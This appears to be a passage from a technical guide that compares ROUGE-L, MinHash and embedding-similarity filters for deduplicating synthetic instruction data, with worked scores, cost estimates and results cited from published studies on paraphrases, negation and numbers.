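| (1) and (2) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| (1) and (3) | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| (5) and (6) | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| (1) and (4) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

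With single words or either kind of character shingle, the opposite requests (5) and (6) are the most similar pair, as they are with ROUGE-L. With shingles of two or more words, (1) and (2) are the most similar, but only because the instructions about bonds are shorter. Adding "not" to (1) gives "Write a short story about a dragon who is not afraid of fire", which scores 8/13, or 0.62, against (1) with three-word shingles. That is higher than the 0.54 for (2), which asks for the same story as (1). In general, inserting a word in the middle of an instruction leaves one more shared shingle than replacing a word there, so MinHash is no better than ROUGE-L at detecting negation.

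Character shingles make this worse because they give long words more weight, and "not" has only three letters. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses three-character shingles and a threshold of 0.85 by default. With exact scores, a filter that applied those settings to the sample instructions alone would wrongly delete (6) and wrongly keep (2). Comparing the responses as well would probably help, since reasons to buy bonds and reasons to avoid them should have less wording in common.

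Character shingles count different forms of a word, such as "summarise" and "summarising", as partial matches, and they work in languages that don't put spaces between words. To make word shingles, Penedo and colleagues had to find word-splitting software for Chinese, Thai and many other languages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, which also covers many languages, kept the 14 bands of 8 but used five-character shingles.

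Shingles of either kind handle changes of order better than ROUGE-L. The two requests about vaccines, which have the same words in a different order, share five of nine three-word shingles and score 0.56, slightly more than the pair (1) and (2). A threshold low enough to delete (2) would therefore also delete the reordered request. ROUGE-L also scores the vaccine pair at 0.56, but it scores (1) and (2) at 0.92, so a ROUGE-L threshold chosen to catch changed words would miss the reordered request.

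No shingle length finds the paraphrase (4). Its highest score against (1) is 0.16, mostly because both contain the letters of "a dragon". The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges the same limitation for paraphrases and translations.

### Settings and results on questions and prompts

Developers who use MinHash on questions tend to choose lower thresholds than those for web pages. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalReasoning*, had a language model write 2.8 million questions based on web documents, and filtered them at a threshold of 0.55. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, used 0.6 on questions that a model had extracted from university textbooks. (The choice of threshold is a subject of its own, which a later section covers.)

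Both teams say their filter works at the word level but don't give the shingle length, which makes the thresholds hard to interpret. The questions in *NaturalReasoning* average 55 words. Two questions of that length can differ in five widely spaced words and still score above 0.55 with three-word shingles, but in only two words with five-word shingles. Yuan and colleagues wanted to remove questions that pose the same reasoning task in different ways. Their filter can do this when the wording stays close, but not when the model has rewritten the question.

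Fan and colleagues' filter reduced 945,683 question-and-answer pairs to 767,893, a loss of 19%. The effect varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 72,735 | 39,984 | 45% |
| Biology | 104,320 | 71,693 | 31% |
| Mathematics | 560,162 | 472,740 | 16% |
| Physics | 59,094 | 50,323 | 15% |
| Computer science | 22,212 | 19,433 | 13% |
| Medicine | 125,215 | 111,930 | 11% |
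| Economics | 1,945 | 1,790 | 8% |

Some of the duplicates probably came from the extraction. The model went through each passage under both a strict and a looser set of criteria, so it could extract the same exercise twice. That doesn't explain why chemistry lost so much more than physics. Chemistry textbooks may contain more repeated exercises, or the filter may have deleted exercises that differ only in the compound. The counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

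Fan and colleagues also ran the filter on two existing datasets. It removed 14% of the questions in Nemotron-Science but less than 0.01% of the 1.1 million they took from *NaturalReasoning*. The second result is expected, since Yuan and colleagues had already filtered those questions at a lower threshold.

Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared MinHash with exact matching on 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Exact matching caught 5.81%, while MinHash with 64 hashes, three-word shingles and a threshold of 0.9 caught 31.32%. Schelpe calls these percentages "of duplicates", but they are probably shares of all the prompts, because he describes no labelled set of true duplicates.

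The difference is surprisingly large for such a high threshold. With three-word shingles, a prompt needs at least 59 words for *J* to stay at or above 0.9 after replacing one word in the middle. People may have resent long prompts with small edits, or prompts too short to have any shingles may have matched each other. Without a check of the matches, it isn't clear how many were real duplicates.

People wrote these prompts, so the percentages don't predict what MinHash would find in a generated pool, where the amount of repetition depends on the model and the prompt. Schelpe also says MinHash catches "fuzzy semantic near-duplicates", but this uses "semantic" loosely, because MinHash compares strings of words. It gives (1) and (4) a score of 0 even though they mean the same thing.

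### Running cost compared with ROUGE-L

MinHash is much faster than ROUGE-L for a large pool. For 50,000 instructions of 16 words each, with three-word shingles and 112 hashes, a program computes about 78 million hash values, which takes less than two minutes at a modest speed of a million a second. It then makes 14 lookups per instruction, or 700,000 in total, and checks the candidates. Comparing every pair with ROUGE-L would take around 17 hours at the speed assumed earlier.

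MinHash saves more computation as the pool grows, because ten times as many instructions need ten times as many hashes but about 100 times as many pairwise comparisons. Most of the saving comes from banding, since without it, every pair of signatures must still be compared. In an example from *Finding Similar Items*, comparing every pair of signatures for a million documents takes almost six days at a microsecond per pair.

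Son and colleagues measured how long MinHash deduplication takes on 100 GB of news, about 30 million articles, using 16 bands of 8 hash values and a threshold of 0.8. A standard Python program on 64 logical processor cores took just under six hours, 86% of it spent computing signatures. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator took 17 minutes on four graphics processors, and their own software took just over two minutes on the same hardware.

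They also checked how many near-duplicates banding misses. On a sample of 100,000 articles, comparing every pair of signatures flagged 7,317 documents as near-duplicates, and the Python program with banding flagged 7,284. The loss is very small, but news articles are long and most of their duplicates score well above the threshold, so the result is weak evidence about instructions. Near-duplicate instructions often score around 0.5, and at that score 16 bands of 8 catch only about 6% of pairs.

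A developer can catch more near-duplicates by using shorter bands. *SomaliWeb v1* uses 16 bands of 4, which would catch (1) and (2) about 75% of the time, (1) and (3) 42% and (5) and (6) 27%. With 32 bands of 4, the figure for (1) and (2) rises to 94%. Both settings produce more false candidates, but this adds little computation because checking a pair of instructions exactly takes only a few operations. The exact check also needs a lower threshold, because at the 0.80 that *SomaliWeb v1* uses, (1) and (2) would not count as duplicates even after banding had found them.

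## Filtering by embedding similarity

Neither ROUGE-L nor MinHash can find the paraphrase (4) at a useful threshold. Embeddings offer a way to find it, because the filter compares vectors instead of words. A neural network called an encoder turns each instruction into a vector of several hundred numbers.

### How an encoder produces a vector

Encoders range from a few million parameters to several billion, but most work in a similar way. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, describe a fairly small one from Google with 308 million parameters. It processes a text in four steps:

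1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A transformer with 24 layers computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The vector depends on the text on both sides, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan".
3. It averages the token vectors, a step known as mean pooling, which produces a single vector however long the text is.
4. Two matrix multiplications expand this vector to 3,072 numbers and reduce it to 768 again.

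Inputs to EmbeddingGemma should also begin with a short description of the task, such as "task: search result | query:". The prefix affects the vector, so a developer should use the same one for every instruction in the pool.

Encoders learn to place similar texts together from pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The usual method is contrastive training. The program takes a batch of pairs and computes the similarity between each question and every passage in the batch, then adjusts the encoder so that the right passage scores higher than the rest. In its basic form, the loss for one question is

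−log( *e*^(*s*⁺/*τ*) / Σ *e*^(*s*ⱼ/*τ*) ),

where *s*⁺ is its similarity to the right passage, the sum covers every passage in the batch, and *τ* is a constant called the temperature (unrelated to the setting used when generating text). Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and a question scores 0.8 with the right passage and 0.5 and 0.2 with two others. The fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the right passage scored only 0.5, the fraction would be 0.49 and the loss 0.72.

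Schechter Vera and colleagues extended this method. Some batches include passages that look right but are wrong, and the loss gives these extra weight. The loss leaves out exact duplicates, because otherwise training would push two copies of the same text apart. A separate "spread-out" loss penalises high similarity between random texts, and another loss trains the model to match the vectors of a larger encoder.

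### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

For example, the vectors *a* = (2, 1, 2), *b* = (1, 2, 2) and *c* = (2, −2, 1) each have length √9 = 3. The dot product of *a* and *b* is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. The dot product of *a* and *c* is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so their cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44. Doubling every number in *a* changes neither cosine, because cosine depends only on direction. In practice, programs first scale every vector to length 1, so that the cosine equals the dot product.

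The introduction to Sentence Transformers, a Python library for running encoders, compares three sentences using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder whose vectors have 384 numbers. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have a cosine similarity of 0.67, although they share no words and would therefore have a ROUGE-L score of 0. "He drove to the stadium" has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the first sentence, but their ROUGE-L score would be 0.20 because both contain "the".

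### Comparing every pair

A pool of 100,000 instructions contains about 5 billion pairs. Comparing them all is much more practical with embeddings than with ROUGE-L, because the comparison is one large matrix multiplication, which computers do very efficiently. With 768 numbers per vector, it takes about 15 trillion operations. An ordinary processor running at a reasonable 100 billion operations a second would finish in about two and a half minutes, and a graphics processor running at 10 trillion would finish in under two seconds. Encoding the instructions usually takes longer than comparing them.

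Memory is more of a problem than time. The full table of scores would take up 40 GB, so programs compute it in blocks and keep only the high scores. Sentence Transformers' *Paraphrase Mining* documents a function that does this, with a default block of 5,000 by 100,000 sentences. The function keeps the 100 best matches for each sentence in each block and returns at most 500,000 pairs. A very repetitive pool can exceed these limits. If 100,000 instructions average more than ten matches each, the function will leave some out unless the developer raises the limits.

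Most instruction pools are small enough for this approach. *Brute-force*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's RAPIDS libraries, recommends exact search for a few thousand to a few million vectors. At the speeds above, a million instructions would take about two and a half minutes on the graphics processor or a little over four hours on the ordinary one. Self-Instruct's pool of about 52,000 instructions needs neither clustering nor an index.

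Some developers divide the pool by subject. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tests language models in Russian, compared its synthetic instructions only within each task type. This saves computation and prevents the filter from deleting an instruction for resembling one of a different type. However, it misses duplicates if the generator files the same request under two types.

### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

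A filter only has to check whether each instruction has a neighbour above the similarity threshold, so it doesn't have to compare every pair. An approximate index can usually find such a neighbour by searching a small part of the pool. One common type, the inverted file index (IVF), divides the vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest few clusters to each new vector. RAPIDS's *Primer on vector search indexes* suggests using about as many clusters as the square root of the number of vectors, and searching between 1% and 16% of them.

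For 100,000 instructions, that means about 316 clusters of 316 vectors. Searching the nearest 4% of clusters, or 13, takes about 4,100 comparisons per instruction and 410 million in total. The program also compares each instruction with the 316 cluster centres, which adds 32 million.

The index will miss a neighbour that lies in a cluster it doesn't search. A developer can measure how often this happens by running an exact search on a sample of instructions and calculating the share of true neighbours that the index also found. This share is called recall, and BGE's *Choosing Index*, a tutorial from the developers of a family of encoders, computes it. For deduplication, it makes sense to count only neighbours above the threshold, since the others don't matter.

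Several current tools use approximate search. Minish (2025) describes SemHash, which encodes the texts, indexes the vectors, retrieves the nearest neighbours of each incoming text and removes the text if any neighbour is too similar. Minish lists approximate search and a very small encoder, potion-base-8M, as the defaults. The encoder averages stored token vectors and has no transformer, so it is fast but largely ignores word order. It should give the two reordered requests about vaccines nearly identical vectors.

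*CuratorKIT* keeps its index on disk between runs, so it can reject new instructions that duplicate ones from an earlier run. It uses approximate search if the FAISS library is available and exact search otherwise. The same settings could therefore delete a slightly different set of instructions on two computers if only one has FAISS.

### Comparison within clusters

A simpler way to save computation is to divide the pool into clusters once and compare instructions only with others in the same cluster. The usual method is k-means, which starts with *k* centres. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors, repeating both steps until the centres barely move.

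If 100,000 instructions fall into 100 equal clusters, each cluster has 1,000 instructions and 499,500 pairs. That makes about 50 million pairs in total, a hundredth of the original 5 billion. In general, *k* equal clusters divide the number of pairs by about *k*.

Real clusters are rarely equal in size, especially in a repetitive pool. If one cluster holds 20,000 of the instructions, it contains about 200 million pairs, four times as many as all 100 equal clusters combined.

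Clustering misses every pair split between two clusters, however similar the instructions are. Less similar pairs are more likely to be split, so clustering misses more pairs as the similarity threshold falls. Paraphrases often score lower than near-verbatim copies, so they are more likely to be missed.

*Fine-T2I* used embeddings rather than MinHash to find duplicates among its 44.8 million image prompts. Comparing them all would have meant about 10¹⁵ pairs, so the developers split the prompts into 128 groups, removed duplicates within each group, and then ran a second pass to find duplicates across groups. The second pass was feasible partly because the first had already shrunk the pool. At the end, 5.6 million prompts (12%) remained.

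### SemDeDup

The clustered form of the filter comes from SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues developed for web-scale collections of images and text. It has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each item with an existing model. They used CLIP for images and OPT-125M, a small language model, for text.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, using 50,000 clusters for the images and 11,000 for the text.
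3. Compute the cosine of every pair within each cluster, and count a pair as duplicates if its cosine is above 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is a small number that the developer chooses.
4. Keep one item from each group of duplicates. By default, this is the item least similar to the cluster's centre.

SemDeDup's pseudo-code does step 4 without forming groups. It sorts each cluster by distance from the centre, furthest first, and deletes every item that is too similar to an earlier one, even if it also deletes the earlier one. In the earlier example, (1) is too similar to both (3) and (4), but those two are not too similar to each other. If the order is (3), (1), (4), a greedy filter deletes only (1), while SemDeDup also deletes (4) because it is too similar to (1).

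#### Tests on images and web text

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on LAION-440M, a collection of 440 million captioned images. They deleted different amounts of it, trained a CLIP model on each version for the same number of passes, and measured how accurately each model classified images from ImageNet, a standard test.

| Share of data kept | SemDeDup | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.74% | 68.74% |
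| 63% (SemDeDup) or 60% (random) | 68.66% | 66.12% |
| 50% | 68.27% | not tested |
| 40% | 66.90% | 64.82% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 58.86% |

Removing 37% of LAION's images barely reduced performance, and removing half reduced it by 0.47 percentage points while halving the training time. But the dataset was highly repetitive, with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag in one cluster and about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon in another.

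For text, the SemDeDup paper used a 125-million-parameter language model trained on parts of C4, a collection of web pages, to compare SemDeDup with a MinHash filter that kept 96% of the data. A figure caption states that SemDeDup matched this filter while keeping only 80%, but the paper's tables show worse results for SemDeDup. They report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a set of prompts with answers, perplexity was 29.79 after MinHash and 30.98 after SemDeDup at 80%. On a second collection of texts, the figures were 47.33 and 49.04.

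SemDeDup beat random deletion when both kept 80%, where random deletion gave 31.65 and 50.66. When SemDeDup and MinHash both kept 96%, SemDeDup was very slightly ahead, at 29.69 and 47.18. These results suggest that SemDeDup chose sensible pages to delete, but that C4 had too little repetition to lose 20% without harm.

#### Settings that hardly mattered

The number of clusters made little difference to ImageNet accuracy, which was 66.56% with 10,000 clusters, 66.90% with 50,000 and 67.11% with 70,000 when 40% of LAION was kept. Abbas and colleagues also estimated how many duplicates SemDeDup missed because they fell in different clusters, by comparing a sample of clusters with the 20 clusters nearest to each. With 50,000 clusters, SemDeDup found 94.6% of the duplicates at the threshold that kept 63% of the data, and 89.0% at the lower threshold that kept 40%. The true shares may be a little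 lower, since the estimate ignores duplicates in more distant clusters.

Which copy was kept mattered even less. Accuracy was 66.90% with either the copy furthest from the centre or one chosen at random, and 66.73% with the closest.

All of these tests used pretraining data, and none involved training a model on instructions and responses. Web pages are also much longer than instructions. The result about which copy to keep is the least likely to carry over to instructions, because two copies of an instruction, unlike two copies of a flag, may not be interchangeable. They can come with different responses, one of which may be wrong.

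At strict thresholds on C4, SemDeDup mostly deleted slot variants, such as placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name. This finding probably does apply to instructions, so an embedding filter may delete the robot story (3) before it deletes the paraphrase (4).

#### Later versions

Developers still use SemDeDup with newer encoders. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied it to web text about manufacturing, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 1,000 clusters, after a first pass with MinHash. NVIDIA's documentation for the NeMo Curator version, *Semantic Deduplication*, lists EmbeddingGemma and 100 clusters as the defaults. The developer can keep the "hard" copy, the "easy" copy or a random one from each group. The tool requires a GPU, and NVIDIA estimates that it takes one to two hours to process up to 100,000 documents. So for most instruction pools, it is simpler to compare every pair directly.

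Other recent work changes how the filter decides what to delete after it finds similar pairs. Some filters link similar pairs into groups, so a single false match can join two unrelated groups. *VL-Dedup* (2026), a method for images with captions, limits such errors by blocking any merge that would make a group larger than a set size.

*CuraWeb* (2026) criticises deleting a document because of a single match above a fixed threshold. For cosines between 0.90 and 1, it instead adds up penalties from all the similar documents in the cluster. This method was also designed for web pages, but it seems well suited to slot variants like (3), where the case for deleting one depends on how many others the pool contains. However, a paraphrase with only one close match may survive.

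### Why the same cosine means different things

A cosine of 0.8 can indicate a near-duplicate under one encoder and two barely related texts under another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings rescaled to 0–1. Of these pairs, 24.5% were rated at least 0.8. In the table, precision is the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 that were also rated at least 0.8.

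| Encoder | Agreement with people on order | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders rank the pairs about equally well. The ranking from e5-base matches human judgments slightly better than the others do, but a filter using it with a threshold of 0.8 would delete mostly pairs that people don't consider very similar. A developer who switches encoders therefore has to choose a new threshold.

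Contrastive training helps explain the difference. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 0.3 to every similarity in the earlier example would leave it unchanged. The temperature determines how large the gaps need to be. When the right passage scores 0.05 higher than another, its term in the sum is only 1.6 times as large at a temperature of 0.1, but 148 times as large at 0.01. An encoder trained at 0.01, as E5 was, can therefore reach a low loss with all its scores in a narrow band near the top of the range. The spread-out loss in EmbeddingGemma counters this by pushing the scores of random pairs towards 0.

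Language models that haven't been trained to compare sentences often have a worse problem. Most of the variation in their vectors lies in a few directions, which then dominate the cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. For the ten encoders with well-spread vectors, no measure was noticeably better than cosine. For the nine with crowded vectors, a measure that compares the rank order of the numbers in each vector raised the correlation with the correct answers by about 0.05.

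Encoders trained contrastively were usually less crowded, but E5-Mistral was crowded despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT was well spread without it. Parupudi suggests measuring the share of total variance in the single most variable dimension, and counts an encoder as crowded if this is above 1%. Abbas and colleagues embedded text with OPT-125M, a plain language model, so a modern sentence encoder might have given better results on C4.

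A developer can also convert cosines into predicted human ratings. Tacheny did this by fitting an S-shaped curve for each encoder. After this calibration, precision at 0.8 was between 80% and 85% for all six encoders. Calibration doesn't change the order of the pairs, so it can't help if an encoder ranks (5) and (6) above (1) and (4). The curves also underestimated human ratings on two other datasets, which suggests that a developer would need to fit them on rated pairs of instructions.

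*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) took a similar approach to search for training examples that duplicate test questions. With its encoder, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, and the share of duplicates rose most steeply between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 borrowed from another project would have missed many duplicates.

### Including the response

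The filtering described so far encodes only the instruction. A developer can also pass the response to the encoder, and some tools do this automatically. *CuratorKIT* selects which fields to encode based on the type of task.

As with MinHash, including the response can help separate instructions that look alike, such as (5) and (6). It also separates examples that share a general instruction but have different inputs, although including the input field would also do this.

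But including the response can also make duplicates harder to detect. Samples (1) and (2) make the same request, and a model might answer one with a comedy about a dragon in a bakery and the other with a tragedy about a siege. The combined texts would be less similar than the instructions alone. Including the response therefore suits tasks with one correct answer better than creative ones. If the model writes instructions and responses separately, this method also requires generating every response before filtering.

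The response usually affects the vector much more than the instruction does because it is longer. With mean pooling, a 16-token instruction followed by a 200-token response supplies only 7% of the token vectors in the average. Very long responses may also exceed the encoder's input limit. *ManufactuBERT* encoded long documents in chunks and averaged the results, which would dilute the instruction in the same way. A developer who wants both parts to count can encode them separately and set a threshold for each.

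Longer texts also tend to have higher cosine similarities, whatever they are about. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With BGE, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would treat typical unrelated comments as duplicates.

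Length may not be the only cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) joined sentences into longer texts and found that the embeddings were more similar to one another when the meaning changed from one sentence to the next. A response normally stays on the subject of its instruction, so the effect may be weaker in an instruction pool. Even so, a threshold chosen for instructions alone may not suit instructions with responses, so the developer should set it again.

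## Duplicates each method misses and distinct instructions it deletes

ROUGE-L measures how many words two instructions share in the same order, MinHash estimates how many unbroken runs of words they share, and cosine similarity mostly reflects their subject matter, with some influence from wording. Most of the methods' errors follow from these differences. The table assumes a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7, MinHash settings meant for web pages (five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8 hashes), and a cosine threshold suited to the encoder.

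| Kind of sameness | ROUGE-L | MinHash | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| One synonym swapped, as in (1) and (2) | Deletes, except in very short instructions | Usually misses in short instructions | Usually deletes |
| Same words in another order | Often misses | Usually misses in short instructions | Usually deletes |
| Paraphrase, as in (1) and (4) | Misses | Misses | Deletes if the threshold is low enough |
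| Translation | Misses | Misses | Deletes only if the encoder covers both languages |
| Same topic, different request | Keeps | Keeps | Wrongly deletes some |
| Slot variant, as in (1) and (3) | Deletes if the frame makes up most of the text | Usually keeps in short instructions, unless the slot is at one end | Depends on how much the new words change the topic |
| Small change that alters the request, as in (5) and (6) | Wrongly deletes | Usually keeps in short instructions, wrongly deletes in long ones | Usually wrongly deletes |
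| Same solution, different story | Misses | Misses | Usually misses |

Exact copies have the same words, shingles and vector, so every method finds them. Replacing a word with a synonym or moving a clause lowers both lexical scores but leaves the subject almost unchanged, so the vector should change very little.

### Paraphrases and translations

Lexical methods miss paraphrases because a paraphrase can share very few words with the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared short software and clinical instructions with full restatements of them. The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.06, even with single words as the unit. A translation can share even less. "Nenne drei Gründe, in Anleihen zu investieren" is (5) in German, and the two share only the word "in". Their ROUGE-L score is 0.14, and they have no shingles of two or more words in common. An encoder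 can match them if its training placed the two languages close together, but one trained only on English probably won't.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* tested published filters on pairs that each matched a training example with a question from one of two programming tests. A language model had judged that both items in each pair posed the same task. MinHash at a threshold of 0.8, combined with a search for shared runs of 13 words, removed 0.09% of the pairs for one test and none for the other. The best single method removed 6.5%. Embeddings can also miss most of these pairs, since an encoder designed for code removed only 0.2% at a threshold of 0.8. Some of the pairs are harder to detect than ordinary paraphrases, because the paper also counts a more general version of a task as a duplicate.

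Encoders also respond to wording when the meaning stays the same. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, used a language model to paraphrase nine sets of English sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Paraphrasing lowered the correlation between the encoders' scores and the human ratings by an average of 3.9 points out of 100 across five encoders, and by 10.5 on one of the sets. Larger encoders were no less sensitive to wording. Qwen3-Embedding lost 5.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 4.2 at 0.6 billion.

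The paraphrases themselves may account for some of this drop. A language model rated their similarity to the originals at 4.26 out of 5 on average, so a few probably changed the meaning. The test doesn't show how many paraphrases fall below any particular threshold, but it suggests that two rewordings of the same instruction can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

### Different requests on the same topic

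Embeddings can also make the opposite error and match instructions that share only a subject. In *From Amateur to Master*, Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) generated textbooks and exam questions with a language model and compared them with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They removed every sample with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a test question, but described these samples as covering topics that anyone studying the subject would meet.

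Their examples only partly support this description. Here are four of them, with the ROUGE-L score and the Jaccard similarity for three-word shingles added:

| Generated question | MMLU question | Cosine | ROUGE-L | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the primary difference between classical conditioning and operant conditioning?" | "What is the major difference between classical and operant conditioning?" | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
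| "What is a sampling distribution, and how is it constructed?" | "What is a sampling distribution?" | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| A 95-word problem about a club choosing a committee of 5 from 15 members, then assigning roles | How many committees of 5 can be chosen from 15 people | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| "What fundamental economic problem does microeconomics primarily address?" | "The primary focus of microeconomics is" | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0 |

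Both pairs above 0.9 are nearly duplicates. The questions about conditioning are the same question, and a good answer to the longer question about sampling distributions also answers the shorter one. The pairs at 0.83 are harder to judge. The committee problem contains the whole test question and adds a story about a fundraising event. The two microeconomics questions probably have different answers, one about scarcity and the other about how households and firms make decisions. No threshold could reliably separate these two pairs, because their cosines differ by less than 0.003.

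*CuraWeb* reports that, in a much larger collection of web pages, 85% of pairs with a cosine between 0.90 and 0.92 were false matches, as were 37.5% of pairs between 0.99 and 1.00. It notes that specialised technical documents are especially prone to false matches because they share so much terminology. Web pages are longer than instructions, which tends to raise their cosines, so the false-match rates may be lower for instructions at the same threshold. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that 60–85% of pairs with a cosine above 0.8 in its code comparisons were true duplicates.

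### Slot variants

ROUGE-L deletes slot variants whenever the shared frame is long enough. For MinHash, the spacing of the changes matters as much as the length of the text. A long page with one changed name keeps nearly all its shingles, but if one word in every 20 changes, a quarter of the five-word shingles change and the Jaccard similarity falls to 0.6. This probably explains why *CuraWeb* found so many templated pages after MinHash, such as tax calculators for different places and reference sheets for colour codes. Some clusters of these pages contained hundreds of thousands of pages, and up to 99.96% of a cluster was redundant. A second pass with embeddings removed 19.4% of the documents that MinHash had kept.

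*Fine-T2I* uses embeddings instead of MinHash to keep prompts that share a sentence pattern but describe different pictures. Its filter, which used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with a cosine threshold of 0.8, kept 5,555,147 prompts, about 12% of the pool.

That count doesn't show whether the filter kept the right prompts. The pool may have been extremely repetitive, or the filter may have deleted many prompts that differed in meaning. Tacheny's comparison gives some reason to suspect such deletions, because people gave lower scores to about a third of the sentence pairs that this encoder scored at 0.8 or above.

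Embedding similarity depends partly on sentence frames, since SemDeDup's strict thresholds on C4 mostly caught templated pages. Removing pages without a common template, such as the different advertisements for Nike shoes that Abbas and colleagues found in one cluster, required looser thresholds.

How an encoder treats a slot variant depends largely on how much the changed word alters the topic. An unfamiliar place name may alter it very little. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised test of factual knowledge, started from a set that included 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded. The paper found that a cosine threshold of 0.77 worked well for detecting overly similar questions. By contrast, replacing the frightened dragon in (1) with a senator accused of fraud moves the request from fantasy to politics. An embedding filter would be more likely to keep this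 variant, although a ROUGE-L filter scores it at 0.75 and deletes it. The robot story (3) lies between these cases because it is still a short story about a character's fear.

### Small changes that alter the request

A negation, a different number or an extra condition can change what counts as a good response while leaving nearly all of the text the same. MinHash often keeps both versions of a short instruction, but only because it fails to flag most pairs that differ by one word, whether or not that word changes the meaning.

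#### Negation

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negation of the headline. People rated the paraphrase's similarity to the original at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. For example, bge-base gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96. ROUGE-L has the same problem, giving 0.67 to the paraphrase and 0.93 to the original with "not" added.

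The headline is a fairly extreme example. Cao also tested a large set of human-rated sentence pairs, negating the first sentence of each. For pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in about 23% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the figure was 52%. An embedding filter therefore has the most trouble with loose paraphrases, where it is most needed because the lexical methods miss them.

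Adding a negation changes the similarity score even less in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) adds "not" to a 44-word sentence about the availability of research grants. The cosine similarity with the original is 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for a harmless change of two words. The same insertion gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.99 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 with five-word shingles. At that Jaccard similarity, MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes flags the pair 92% of the time. All three methods would probably delete the negated sentence.

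#### Numbers

Encoders also represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Averaged over 13 encoders and 18 number formats, the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity with the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%. Average accuracy was 62% on decimals such as 0.8, where the best encoder reached 74%, but no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

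*TabEmbed* (2026) found something similar with Qwen3-Embedding. As the researchers varied a value, its similarity to a condition such as "Revenue greater than 500" often had little or no relation to whether the value met the condition.

Neither test compares two instructions directly, so neither gives the rate of wrong deletions. However, their results suggest that relying on cosine similarity is risky for mathematics problems, where a changed number usually means a changed answer. In other instructions a changed number can matter little, as with "List three reasons" and "List four reasons", which call for nearly the same response.

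#### Evidence from deployed filters

Frias tested negations, numbers and conditions together in an AI agent system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The check wrongly approved all 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit, which scored 0.96, changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. The lowest score was 0.83, so a duplicate filter with the same encoder and a threshold of 0.8 would have deleted all 56.

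Edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity nearly always scored higher than faithful rewrites. For negations and deleted conditions, the ordering was close to random.

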